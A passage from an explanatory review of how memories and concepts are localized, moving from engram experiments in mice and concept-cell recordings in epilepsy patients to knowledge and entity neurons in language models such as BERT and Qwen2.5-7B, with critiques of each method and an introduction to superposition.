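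Temporary silencing had a weaker effect. When Zhou and colleagues silenced the high-CREB cells with a drug before a tone test, freezing fell from 65 to 41 percent. In a repeat of the experiment, freezing returned to normal the next day without the drug. Silencing a similar number of control cells had no effect.

### Events close in time share cells

Learning makes the cells involved more excitable for some hours. If excitability decides which cells hold a memory, a second event during that period should recruit many of the same cells. *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time* (Cai, Aharoni and colleagues, 2016) tested this in CA1, part of the hippocampus, using miniature microscopes mounted on the heads of mice.

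Each mouse explored three unfamiliar chambers, visiting A seven days before C and B five hours before C. The cells active in B and C overlapped more than those active in A and C, although similar numbers of cells were active each time. In a separate experiment that tagged active cells, the overlap was above chance for visits five hours apart and at chance for visits seven days apart.

The mice's behavior followed the same pattern. Two days after the visit to C, they received a shock there. They later froze as much in B as in C, although they had never been shocked in B, and they froze less in A.

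Experiments on older mice, whose CA1 neurons are less excitable, suggest that the shared cells cause this spread of fear. Mice aged 14 to 18 months showed no extra overlap after five hours, and their fear of C did not spread to B. When the team used a drug to activate the same small group of CA1 cells before both visits, the mice froze more in the chamber where they had not been shocked than mice given the drug only before the second visit.

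In *Competition between engrams influences fear memory formation and recall* (2016), Rashid, Josselyn and others found a similar time limit in the lateral amygdala. Mice learned to fear two different cues 1.5, 6, 18 or 24 hours apart. The second memory was stronger than usual when the gap was 1.5 or 6 hours, but not when it was 18 or 24. Memories formed 6 hours apart shared cells, but those formed 24 hours apart did so only when the researchers artificially excited the first memory's cells just before the second training session.

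*Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* (2024) reports that two memories can still become linked after the time limit, even days after they form, if their cells become active together after learning.

### A real location that could have been different

Killing the high-CREB cells after training removed the fear response, but killing them before training did not impair the memory. The memory therefore came to depend on those cells, although other cells could have stored it equally well. It formed in them because a virus had happened to enter them, not because the tone or the shock required those particular cells.

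In a mouse without the virus, natural differences in excitability at the time of learning would influence which cells hold the memory. Two mice with the same memory would both use the lateral amygdala, but not necessarily the same cells within it, so an experimenter could not rely on a map of the cells in one mouse to identify those in the other.

A cell's chance of joining a memory depends on its existing connections as well as its excitability, because it must receive the relevant signals to take part. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, studied connections to the lateral amygdala that fear conditioning does not normally strengthen. When they used light to make these connections capable of strengthening, the memory formed preferentially in the cells they had manipulated.

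Which cells store a memory can depend more on when the animal learns than on what it learns. Zhou and colleagues trained mice to fear a tone, then injected the virus, and three days later taught the same mice to avoid a taste. Silencing the high-CREB cells weakened the taste memory but left the tone memory unchanged. In mice that learned about the tone after the injection, silencing the same kind of cells weakened the tone memory, which suggests that the cells do not specialize in taste.

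This matters for language models because their training usually starts from random weights. Two models trained on the same text could store the same fact in different neurons, so a developer who found them in one model would have to search again in the other. Experiments on mice show that a site can pass a causal test in one network without being the site another network uses, but they cannot show whether this happens in language models. Josselyn's team could remove the memory without searching for it because they had already marked the cells it was likely to enter, much as some training methods for language models assign knowledge to chosen weights.

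### How shared cells limit deletion

Even unrelated memories share some cells by chance. If each memory uses a random 20 percent of the cells in a region, any two memories will have, on average, a fifth of their cells in common. Killing every cell in one memory would therefore remove about a fifth of the cells in each of the others.

One such deletion might do little visible harm, since Josselyn's control mice still remembered the tone after losing nearly that share of their cells. But after three deletions, a fourth memory would on average keep only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of its original cells. Memories formed within hours of each other would lose more because they share more cells.

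The linking experiments give some evidence of how changing one memory affects another. Both teams used extinction, in which an animal meets a feared cue repeatedly without a shock until the fear fades. Rashid's team found that extinguishing the second fear also weakened the first if the mice had learned the two fears 6 hours apart, but not 24 hours apart. Cai and colleagues found no such effect in CA1. They returned mice to chamber B every day for five days without a shock, and the mice remained just as afraid of chamber C.

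The experiments differed in training as well as brain region. Rashid's mice had learned to fear both cues directly, whereas Cai's had been shocked only in C. Extinction is also a poor substitute for deletion, because it can form new engram cells that suppress the original fear memory. A more direct test would be to kill the cells of one linked memory and see how much of the other survives.

### Objections to the evidence

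Adding CREB with a virus makes some cells unusually excitable, so experiments that kill those cells show only that researchers can make a memory depend on cells they choose. Guskjolen and Cembrowski report that natural fluctuations in excitability also influence which cells become part of a memory. They add that nobody has yet shown how much natural changes in CREB influence this selection, and that excitability can change faster than CREB does.

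CREB also helps memories become permanent, so the altered cells might matter because they store the memory better rather than because they were more likely to join it. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested mice 30 minutes after training, before CREB's effect on permanence begins. Extra CREB had not yet strengthened the memory, but silencing the high-CREB cells still reduced freezing from 51 to 29 percent.

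The killing experiment examined only the lateral amygdala, but silencing tagged cells in the dentate gyrus or CA1, without added CREB, also weakens recall. Memory linking also occurs in the retrosplenial cortex, outside the regions that Cai and Rashid studied. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories formed close in time* (2025) found more overlap between the cells representing two chambers when mice explored them 5 hours apart than when they explored them 7 days apart. It also found that the cells representing a single chamber changed substantially over a week, so a memory's location may not stay fixed even within one brain.

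A more serious objection is that the mice may have lost the fear response without losing the whole memory. *Selective erasure of a fear memory* suggests that the memory was "permanently erased". The fear response did not recover over 12 days, which makes temporary suppression less likely, and the dead cells cannot hold a silent engram. However, Josselyn acknowledges that fear learning may leave a broader trace in other amygdala cells or elsewhere in the brain, and freezing at a tone would not reveal everything in that trace.

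Successful retraining also doesn't show whether a trace of the original memory survived. A surviving trace might speed up relearning, but a normal mouse learns from a single pairing of tone and shock, so the difference would be hard to see. An experimenter would need weaker training to detect it, along with control mice that had lost the same number of cells before any training.

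## Concept cells and the grandmother cell debate

In the mouse experiments, a cell counted as an engram cell if it had been active during learning. In people, neuroscientists have also looked for cells that respond to one familiar person or thing. In 2005 they reported finding dozens, which revived an old argument about whether a single brain cell can represent a single concept.

### Lettvin's story and three kinds of code

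The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a fictional Russian neurosurgeon destroys all of the several thousand neurons that represent a patient's mother, and the patient loses the concept of her. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers. Lettvin borrowed a character from Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, according to Zimmer (2009) in *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?*. The term later came to suggest a single cell, rather than thousands, that responds only to one's grandmother and represents her by itself.

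The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar in 1967. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at a particular angle and pass signals to cells that respond to more complex shapes. Konorski suggested that this hierarchy ends in cells that each respond to one familiar face or object, with several cells for each. In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued for a milder version, in which a small number of active cells at the top of the hierarchy jointly represent what a person sees. He compared these cells to a college of cardinals. Charles Sherrington had earlier favored a "million-fold democracy", in which no cell means much without the others.

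Two numbers separate these views: how many cells are active for each item, and how many items each cell responds to. Suppose N cells represent U items, each item activates k cells, and each cell responds to m items. The number of matching pairs is U × k if one counts by item and N × m if one counts by cell, so

k / N = m / U = a

Neuroscientists call the fraction a the sparseness of the code, and a lower value means a sparser code. With 10,000 cells and 1,000 items, three codes might look like this:

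| Code | Sparseness | Cells active for each item | Items for each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Sparse distributed | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| Dense distributed | 50% | 5,000 | 500 |

In a local code, each cell represents only one item, but many cells can represent the same item. A grandmother cell in the strict sense is the extreme case, in which each item also has only one cell.

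### Recordings from epilepsy patients

When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brain for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the electrode tips can pick up the firing of individual neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients as they looked at pictures on a laptop. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

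Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team then showed the patient three to eight different views of each subject whose picture had made a cell fire. Over 21 sessions, the team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 combined the firing of several neighboring neurons. A response counted only if it included at least two spikes and exceeded the unit's average background firing by five standard deviations. By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded on average to only 2.8 percent of the pictures.

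Of the 132 units, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject: 38 to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a food. One unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, averaging nearly five spikes, and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her costumed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Eight of the 132 units responded to both a subject and its written name, but not to other names.

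A visual feature shared by the pictures could not easily explain a response to a written name. Another recording, which combined the activity of several neurons, showed a response to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The response therefore followed what the patient believed the picture showed. Neuroscientists now call a cell that responds to a person or thing across pictures and names a "concept cell".

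### How many cells respond to one concept?

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated the sparseness of this code from 1,425 units in 34 sessions. They treated each unit as either responding or not, and assumed that all units were equally sparse. They started by treating every sparseness value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used the number of pictures that drew a response in each session to work out which values were most plausible. The average was 0.54 percent, and they concluded that the true value probably lies between 0.2 and 1 percent.

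The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, and an adult recognizes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object. Multiplying each figure by the sparseness gives

cells for each concept ≈ 0.0054 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 5 million

concepts for each cell ≈ 0.0054 × (10,000 to 30,000) ≈ 50 to 150

The same reasoning shows why finding even one Aniston cell implies that there are many. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, which makes 3,696 pairs of a unit and a picture. Multiplying the number of pairs by the sparseness gives the number of responses to expect:

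| Hypothesis | Sparseness | Expected responses in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept has one cell of its own | 1 in a billion | 0.000004 |
| The cells divide equally among 30,000 concepts, one concept for each cell | 1 in 30,000 | 0.12 |
| Estimate by Waydo and colleagues | 0.54% | 20 |

An average of 16 pictures per session drew a response from at least one unit. If each concept had only one cell, researchers would need about 270,000 sessions to see a single response. A local code with many cells for each concept also predicts far too few responses. The pictures were mostly of familiar people and places, which may have more cells than other concepts, but they would need more than 100 times as many as the average concept to explain the difference.

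The estimate has biases in both directions. Some recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognizing objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive units raises the average sparseness to 0.9 percent. But electrodes also miss silent cells. In one part of the hippocampus, a bundle of four wires is close enough to detect 120 to 140 neurons, but researchers typically identify only one to five per electrode. If the missed cells are silent because each responds to very few concepts, the typical cell could be much closer to a grandmother cell than the recorded ones are. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (Collins and Jin, 2006) argues that the 2005 recordings are compatible with grandmother cells once one allows for silent cells.

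The assumption that all cells are equally sparse also fits the recordings poorly. It predicts that about 16 of the 42 units in a session would respond to at least one picture, but only about eight did. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) used newer recordings and allowed for two groups of cells. In the hippocampus, the best fit had 7 percent of cells responding to 2.6 percent of pictures, and the other 93 percent responding to 0.1 percent. On these figures, an average picture still activates about 0.28 percent of the cells, within the range Waydo and colleagues gave. But about two-thirds of the responses come from the small, more responsive group, so the cells researchers notice are not typical.

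Magyar and Collins also pointed out that a picture can bring several concepts to mind. A picture of Aniston might remind the patient of an episode of a television show, and the recorded cell might represent that memory and not Aniston herself. They therefore wrote the sparseness as

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts for each cell) / total concepts

After correcting for units that combine several neurons, they put the sparseness of the larger group at about 0.06 percent. If a person stores a million concepts, including memories of particular events, then the number of concepts each cell serves multiplied by the number each picture activates must be about 600. Each cell could serve 600 concepts, or each could serve one while every picture activates 600, or the answer could lie in between. The recordings therefore rule out local coding only if a picture activates few concepts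 at a time.

### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that the single-cell recordings fit localist models better than models with distributed codes. In a localist model, each word, face or object has its own unit. His argument depends on distinguishing what a cell responds to from what it codes for. In a well-known localist model of reading, the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" but also partly activates the unit for "blue", because the words share letters. An experimenter recording from the "blue" unit would see it respond to both words, although it codes for only one.

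The Aniston cell is ambiguous in the same way. In a session the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. Bowers could treat this as a weaker response to a related concept. Someone else could say that the cell codes for both actresses, or for a single concept that covers them. If any set of things a cell responds to can count as one concept, no recording could refute local coding.

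Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, provide some support for Bowers's distinction. They found that 33 of 61 concept cells responded to pictures of other things only when the task required the patient to compare them with the cell's preferred concept. A cell can therefore respond to a picture because of what the patient is thinking about, so counting the pictures that activate it may exaggerate how many concepts it codes for.

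Plaut and McClelland replied to Bowers in 2010 in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. They work on parallel distributed processing, in which networks learn their own internal codes, and they argued that experimenters who test only a few items should expect to find selective cells even if the code is distributed. In one experiment that Bowers cited, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces, but it might also have responded to faces that the experimenters never showed.

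This effect can be large. Suppose a cell responds to 100 of the 30,000 things a person can recognize, and researchers show the person 88 of the 30,000 at random. There is about a 75 percent chance that the cell will respond to none of them. If it does respond, there is an 86 percent chance that it will respond to exactly one, and so look like a cell with a single concept. Cells that seem unresponsive present the same problem. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 86 concept cells and acknowledges that the silent units might also have qualified if the researchers had shown the right picture.

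Plaut and McClelland also argue that distributed codes can be sparse. In their models, the task determines how many units become active. If similar inputs need similar outputs, a network learns to share units widely, because sharing helps it generalize. With faces and words, sharing would cause interference, since two similar faces can belong to people with nothing else in common, so the network learns a sparser code. Selective cells for faces are therefore compatible with distributed models.

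Their most important objection is about how a localist system would handle new examples. A person who eats toast every morning has never seen today's slice before, so no cell can already represent it. One cell could represent toast in general, but it would respond the same way to buttered and burnt slices, and the difference sometimes matters. Adding a cell for each variety leaves the same problem for finer distinctions. If the brain instead has a cell for every slice the person has seen, recognizing a new one takes many of these cells, and the knowledge is no longer local. In a distributed code, two slices can share most of their active cells and differ in the rest.

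Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that the theory covers only familiar items and that nobody ever proposed individual neurons for novel faces or unfamiliar words. *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* makes the same complaint about the experimental evidence, which comes mainly from failures to find cells selective for unfamiliar stimuli. This is a fair response to those experiments, but it only partly answers the toast argument, because toast is a familiar category even when the slice is new. A localist could add that one cell at the top of the visual system identifies the slice as toast, while cells lower down represent its details in a distributed way. That would explain how people notice the butter, but not which categories get a cell.

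Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in the estimate might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland show that this cannot be right, because if each cell codes for one concept and only that concept activates it, the sparseness equals one divided by the number of concepts. At a sparseness of 0.2 percent, the whole system could represent only 500 concepts.

Quian Quiroga, whose recordings restarted the argument, has not accepted the grandmother cell interpretation. The 2005 paper gave three reasons: some units responded to more than one person or object, the team could test only a tiny part of what each patient knew, and finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell responds to several. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that local and distributed codes lie on one continuum, so researchers should measure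 where a brain area falls on it. They expect distributed codes in areas that first process sensory input and sparser ones in higher areas. This position is the most useful for interpreting the recordings, because experimenters can estimate sparseness, whereas the number of things a cell codes for depends on how one defines a thing.

### Cells for whole episodes

A concept cell for a friend should fire whenever the person sees that friend, so it cannot by itself distinguish last Tuesday's meeting for coffee from last month's. The hippocampus might store each meeting as a combination of concept cells, some for the friend and others for the café. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) found evidence consistent with this account in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*. Patients learned where items had appeared, and both concept cells and separate location cells fired more on trials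 that the patients learned successfully.

Indexing theory, which some researchers also use to explain the mouse experiments, predicts another kind of cell, called an index cell. It represents one event as a whole and helps bring back the event's parts, but does not respond to any part alone. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, looked for such cells in 30 epilepsy patients. In the first experiment, 16 patients saw a new picture of an animal alongside two pictures of famous faces or places, and made up a vivid story connecting all three. After a short distraction, they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other two pictures.

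The team looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly both when a patient learned an episode and when the patient recalled it. They found 136 among 585 hippocampal neurons, significantly more than when they shuffled the episodes, and 117 of these were specific to a single episode. To check that these were not just concept cells, the team ran a second experiment with 14 other patients, in which they also showed each picture repeatedly outside the memory task. After they excluded responses to the pictures themselves, 38 of 216 neurons still met the original criterion.

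These counts exaggerate how common such cells are, because the team tested each neuron on many episodes and some will pass by chance. In the neighboring parahippocampal region, 15 of 104 neurons passed, which was no more than chance would produce. Many of the 136 hippocampal neurons may therefore be false positives, although the total is higher than chance would produce. Patients learned and recalled each episode only once, so nobody knows whether the same cells would respond a second time.

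These cells are linked less strongly to successful memory than to episodes. The team did not find a significant number of them when it analyzed forgotten episodes alone, but there were fewer forgotten episodes than remembered ones, and the difference in results disappeared when the team compared equal numbers of each. A cell might signal an episode even when the patient fails to recall it.

If these are index cells, they resemble the engram cells in the mouse experiments more than they resemble grandmother cells. Under indexing theory, such a cell has no prior preference and becomes attached to an event during learning, through a process like allocation. Kolibius and colleagues expect each episode to involve a group of cells, with some cells belonging to more than one group.

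### A test that both sides could accept

In the terms used for engrams, the patients' recordings provide evidence of specificity and, in the experiment on episodes, some evidence of reactivation. They cannot establish necessity (that recall depends on a selective cell) or sufficiency (that activating the cell would be enough to bring the concept to mind), because the experiments neither silenced nor stimulated the selective cells. High selectivity also does not show that a cell is the only one representing a concept, and the estimate of several million cells for each concept makes that very unlikely.

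Concept cells may not be necessary for recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of both medial temporal lobes can generally still perceive images normally, so concept cells there may help people remember Aniston without being needed to recognize her. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* reports that an artificial network could still categorize its inputs after researchers removed the units specific to a category. It also points out that no known patient has lost the ability to recognize just one face. This is weaker evidence, because even if each face had its own cells, a stroke or tumor would rarely destroy only the cells for one face.

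Bowers and other defenders of grandmother cells want researchers to measure how selectively units in localist models, which contain such cells, respond to familiar items, and to compare the results with real neurons. This comparison would account for the partial responses that localist models also produce. But distributed models can learn selective units too, so a match would not settle whether the brain has grandmother cells.

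Plaut and McClelland's own account of local knowledge implies a stronger test. In the localist reading model, removing the unit for "time" erases the model's knowledge of that word but leaves its knowledge of other words intact. Bowers likewise defines a localist unit as one that codes for a single familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else. An experimenter could therefore take a brain region that recognition depends on, remove all the cells there that respond to one familiar person, and test whether the subject still recognizes other familiar people. Nobody could do this to a patient, but researchers can do it in artificial networks, including language models with neurons that respond to a single entity.

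How informative the result is would depend on which other people the subject was tested on. At a sparseness of 0.54 percent, removing every cell for one concept would remove only about 0.54 percent of the cells for an unrelated one, compared with a fifth in the earlier calculation for mice. The subject would probably seem to have lost only one concept, even though each missing cell had helped represent dozens of others. The two theories' predictions differ more clearly for related concepts, such as Aniston and Kudrow, which may share many cells. They also differ after repeated deletions. After 100 of them, an unrelated concept would have only about 58 percent of its original cells left if the code is distributed, and all of them if it is local.

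## Neurons in language models that answer to one entity

Someone studying a language model can record every neuron on any text, switch some of them off, and restore them afterwards, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a patient. Researchers have used these methods to search for neurons tied to one fact and, more recently, to one person, place or work.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term "knowledge neuron" for a neuron that helps a model express a particular fact. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. The version they used has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons.

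To find the neurons for a fact such as Ireland's capital, they gave BERT several wordings of it with a blank in place of "Dublin", and scored every neuron at the blank. Write m for a neuron's normal activation, and P(a) for the probability of "Dublin" when that neuron's activation is a and everything else stays the same. The score adds up the slope of P as the activation rises from zero to m:

score = m × ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα = P(m) − P(0)

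The score is how much the probability of "Dublin" falls when only that neuron is switched off. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then dropped any that did not recur in most of the wordings, because a neuron that responds to the grammar of one sentence should not respond to the others.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts, mostly in the top layers. The researchers adjusted the cut-off for selecting neurons until the average fell between two and five, so the small number partly reflects that choice. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. When the researchers instead chose neurons for being highly active, setting those to zero lowered the probability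 by only 1.5 percent.

The suppression test partly repeats the selection step, because the score used to select neurons already measures the effect of silencing them. Sentences from the web provided a more independent check. The knowledge neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on sentences that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer.

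Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, or about 30 percent of each fact's neurons. Facts with different relations shared about 2 percent. Deleting the neurons for Ireland's capital would therefore remove, on average, almost a third of the neurons for another country's capital.

A 29 percent drop also may not change the answer. If "Dublin" starts with a probability of 0.60 and the next candidate has 0.10, "Dublin" falls to about 0.43 and is still the most likely answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that suppressing knowledge neurons usually shifted the probabilities without changing which word the model preferred.

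Niu and colleagues also applied the method to grammar, testing how BERT matches words like "this" and "these" to singular and plural nouns, as in "this horse" and "these horses". Using 1,000 pairs of sentences, they traced the choice to two neurons, one in layer 10 for "this" and "that" and one in layer 9 for "these" and "those". They concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities about which words appear in which settings, rather than knowledge.

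The grammar result doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model has to store grammar somewhere, so finding grammar neurons doesn't show that the method is defective, and the fact neurons could be just as real. But the result removes one argument for knowledge neurons, because finding a few influential neurons no longer suggests that they store facts in particular. Some of them may respond to words that often occur together, as Niu and colleagues also found.

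### Looking for an entity instead of a fact

Dai and colleagues varied the wording of one fact, whereas Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, varied the fact and kept the subject the same. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and looked for a neuron that responded strongly to all of them. They call such a neuron an entity cell, by analogy with the grandmother cell.

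They read each neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they subtracted the neuron's average activation on 399 unrelated prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. The result, z, measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron. They then ranked all the neurons by a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

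Three invented neurons show how the score works:

| Neuron | z on four prompts about one entity | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong and steady | 8, 9, 10, 9 | 9 | 0.71 | 115 |
| B: strong but erratic | 2, 18, 4, 12 | 9 | 6.4 | 13 |
| C: weak but steady | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 | 1 | 0.07 | 14 |

Neuron A scores much higher. But a weak neuron can also score well if its readings happen to match, which is more likely with few prompts. Yona and colleagues used two prompts per entity and warn that this can make individual results unstable. The score also doesn't compare responses across entities, so a neuron that responded to every famous name could in principle rank first for all of them.

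Yona and colleagues tested 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. Nearly every entity had a different top neuron. The search covered all 28 layers, but for 99 percent of the entities the top neuron lay in layers 0 to 5. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in the last layers of the network. The two results are compatible because Yona and colleagues examined neurons at the entity's name, while Dai and colleagues examined them at the blank where the answer goes. A model could identify the subject in early layers and determine the answer in later ones.

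The three pairs of entities that shared a neuron are Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the team read the activations at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than the entity. Many of the other entities are films with everyday words as titles, such as *Up*, *Cars* and *Flight*, and their neurons may also respond to the word.

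Other tests suggest that at least some of the neurons respond to more than a particular string of letters. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. The concept cells in patients' brains similarly responded to written names as well as pictures. After the further training that turns Qwen2.5-7B into a chat assistant, 190 of the 200 entities still had the same top neuron. If the top neurons had been accidental choices among near-ties, more of them would probably have changed.

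### Suppressing the Obama neuron

To test whether recall depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues asked the model questions about the entity while multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scaled recall so that the unmodified model scores 1 and a score near 0 means the model does little better than it would with an unfamiliar name.

With the Obama neuron at −3, recall for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial drop in recall for the matching entity without a general breakdown of the model.

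Multiplying by −3 does much more than delete the neuron. For a neuron with activation m and value vector v, multiplying the activation by α changes the layer's output by

(α − 1)mv

Setting α = 0 deletes the neuron's contribution, which changes the output by −mv. Setting α = −3 changes it by −4mv, four times as much, and makes the neuron push the running representation in the opposite direction from normal. This could prevent recall even if the neuron were only modestly important, because the reversed signal might cancel what other neurons added about Obama. The result at α = 0 matters more to a developer who wants to delete knowledge. Yona and colleagues show that result for Obama only as a point on a curve, without stating a number, and they do not report how many of the 131 neurons would pass at α = 0.

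The Trump control is also easy to pass. If the Obama neuron is nearly silent when the prompt names Trump, multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing. The control therefore confirms that the neuron is selective, but not that the model needs this particular neuron to recall facts about Obama. To test that, an experimenter could change the running representation by the same amount in a different direction while the model answers questions about Obama. Questions about Joe Biden or Michelle Obama would be a harder test of selectivity than questions about Trump, since related people are more likely to share neurons.

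### Switching an entity on

The team then tried to make the model recall facts about an entity that the prompt did not name. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the neuron to a value based on its activation when the name was present. A test counted as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

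They used only the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test, with two questions about each. The unmodified model met the standard on 109 of these 262 questions when given the real name, so they tested the intervention on those 109. Activating the matching neuron succeeded on 63.3 percent of them, compared with 1.8 percent for a neuron matched to a different entity. Activating several neurons worked little better than activating one, with 42 of 79 entities passing instead of 41.

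Before activating the neuron, the team set the internal state at the position of X to the average for many entities. This step alone also succeeded on 1.8 percent of the questions, so the average state did not contain the answers. But it in effect marked X for later layers as some well-known entity, so the neuron only had to shift the model towards a particular one.

The team also tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the difference between the average value and the entity's own, and reported the best one. Nine independent attempts with a 1.8 percent success rate would produce at least one success only about 15 percent of the time, so chance alone cannot explain the 63.3 percent result. A fixed strength would probably have scored lower, though, and some successes may have needed activations far beyond any that occur in normal text.

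An effect at 100 times a neuron's usual strength is weak evidence of what the neuron does at its usual strength, because a model can react differently to small and large changes to its activations in the same direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, so an ordinary neuron's effects may vary less with strength.

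### Weaker results in other models

Yona and colleagues repeated the analysis on six other models. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with 123 neurons passing the suppression test. The newer Qwen3-8B also had most of its candidate neurons in early layers, but suppressing and activating them had weaker effects. The models from other developers did worse:

| Model | Entities that passed suppression, out of 200 | Entities that also passed activation |
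|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four other model families, different spellings, acronyms and languages led to the same neuron only 30 to 50 percent of the time. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall for the control entity. The method always returns a top-ranked neuron, so a candidate is weak evidence unless it passes the later tests. Yona and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data might explain the difference, but they did not test this.

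The choice of entities also favored a positive result. The team began with countries, cities and widely known people, then added the most popular entities from a set of quiz questions. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of people, places and works in its training text, so most of these cannot have their own neuron in those layers. Even in this model, where the evidence is strongest, a rare pathogen or an obscure laboratory technique might not have one.

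### Does the neuron hold the facts?

A neuron in layer 2 writes the same vector whether the question is about Obama's wife, birthplace or political party, so later layers must combine that vector with the question to produce the right answer. The vector might contain some of the facts, but the simpler explanation is that it identifies Obama and later layers store most of the model's facts about him. Yona and colleagues accept this explanation and describe the neurons as access points to "distributed factual circuits".

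If that is right, deleting the neuron would produce something like a silent engram. Retraining the model on a few facts about Obama should then restore the others, and the model might answer a question about the 44th president even without retraining. Yona and colleagues ran neither test. They changed activations while the model was running and left the weights as they were, so the experiments show that the neuron has a causal role in recalling the facts, but not that the facts can be edited there.

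For some purposes, blocking access to a fact would be enough. A company that wants its chatbot to stop discussing a private person could suppress the neuron that responds to that person's name, if there is one. But someone with a copy of the weights could restore the neuron or retrain the model. Dangerous knowledge also consists largely of methods, and it is unclear what would activate a neuron for a method as a name does for a person. Someone asking how to make a virus spread more easily may not need to name the virus.

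### Superposition

The theory that guided much of this research until recently implies that a neuron that responds to one entity is unusual. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network, because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

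A layer with only two neurons could represent three features. One neuron's activation gives the horizontal position of a point on a flat surface, and the other's gives the vertical position. Each feature could be an arrow of length 1 from the center of a clock face, with Obama pointing to 12 o'clock, influenza to 4 and the French language to 8. The vertical neuron takes part in all three features and the horizontal neuron in two, so neither has a single meaning.

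The network can still tell the features apart by measuring how far the point lies along each arrow. When only Obama is present, the reading is 1 along the 12 o'clock arrow and −0.5 along the other two. An MLP layer suppresses negative numbers, so later layers receive only the Obama signal. If Obama and influenza occur together, each has a reading of 0.5, and if all three features occur together, they cancel out. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely appear together, which is true of many subjects that people write about.

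This example also shows that something spread over several neurons can have a compact description. Influenza involves both neurons, but a single number is enough to describe it along its own arrow. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find such arrows. The autoencoder describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list.

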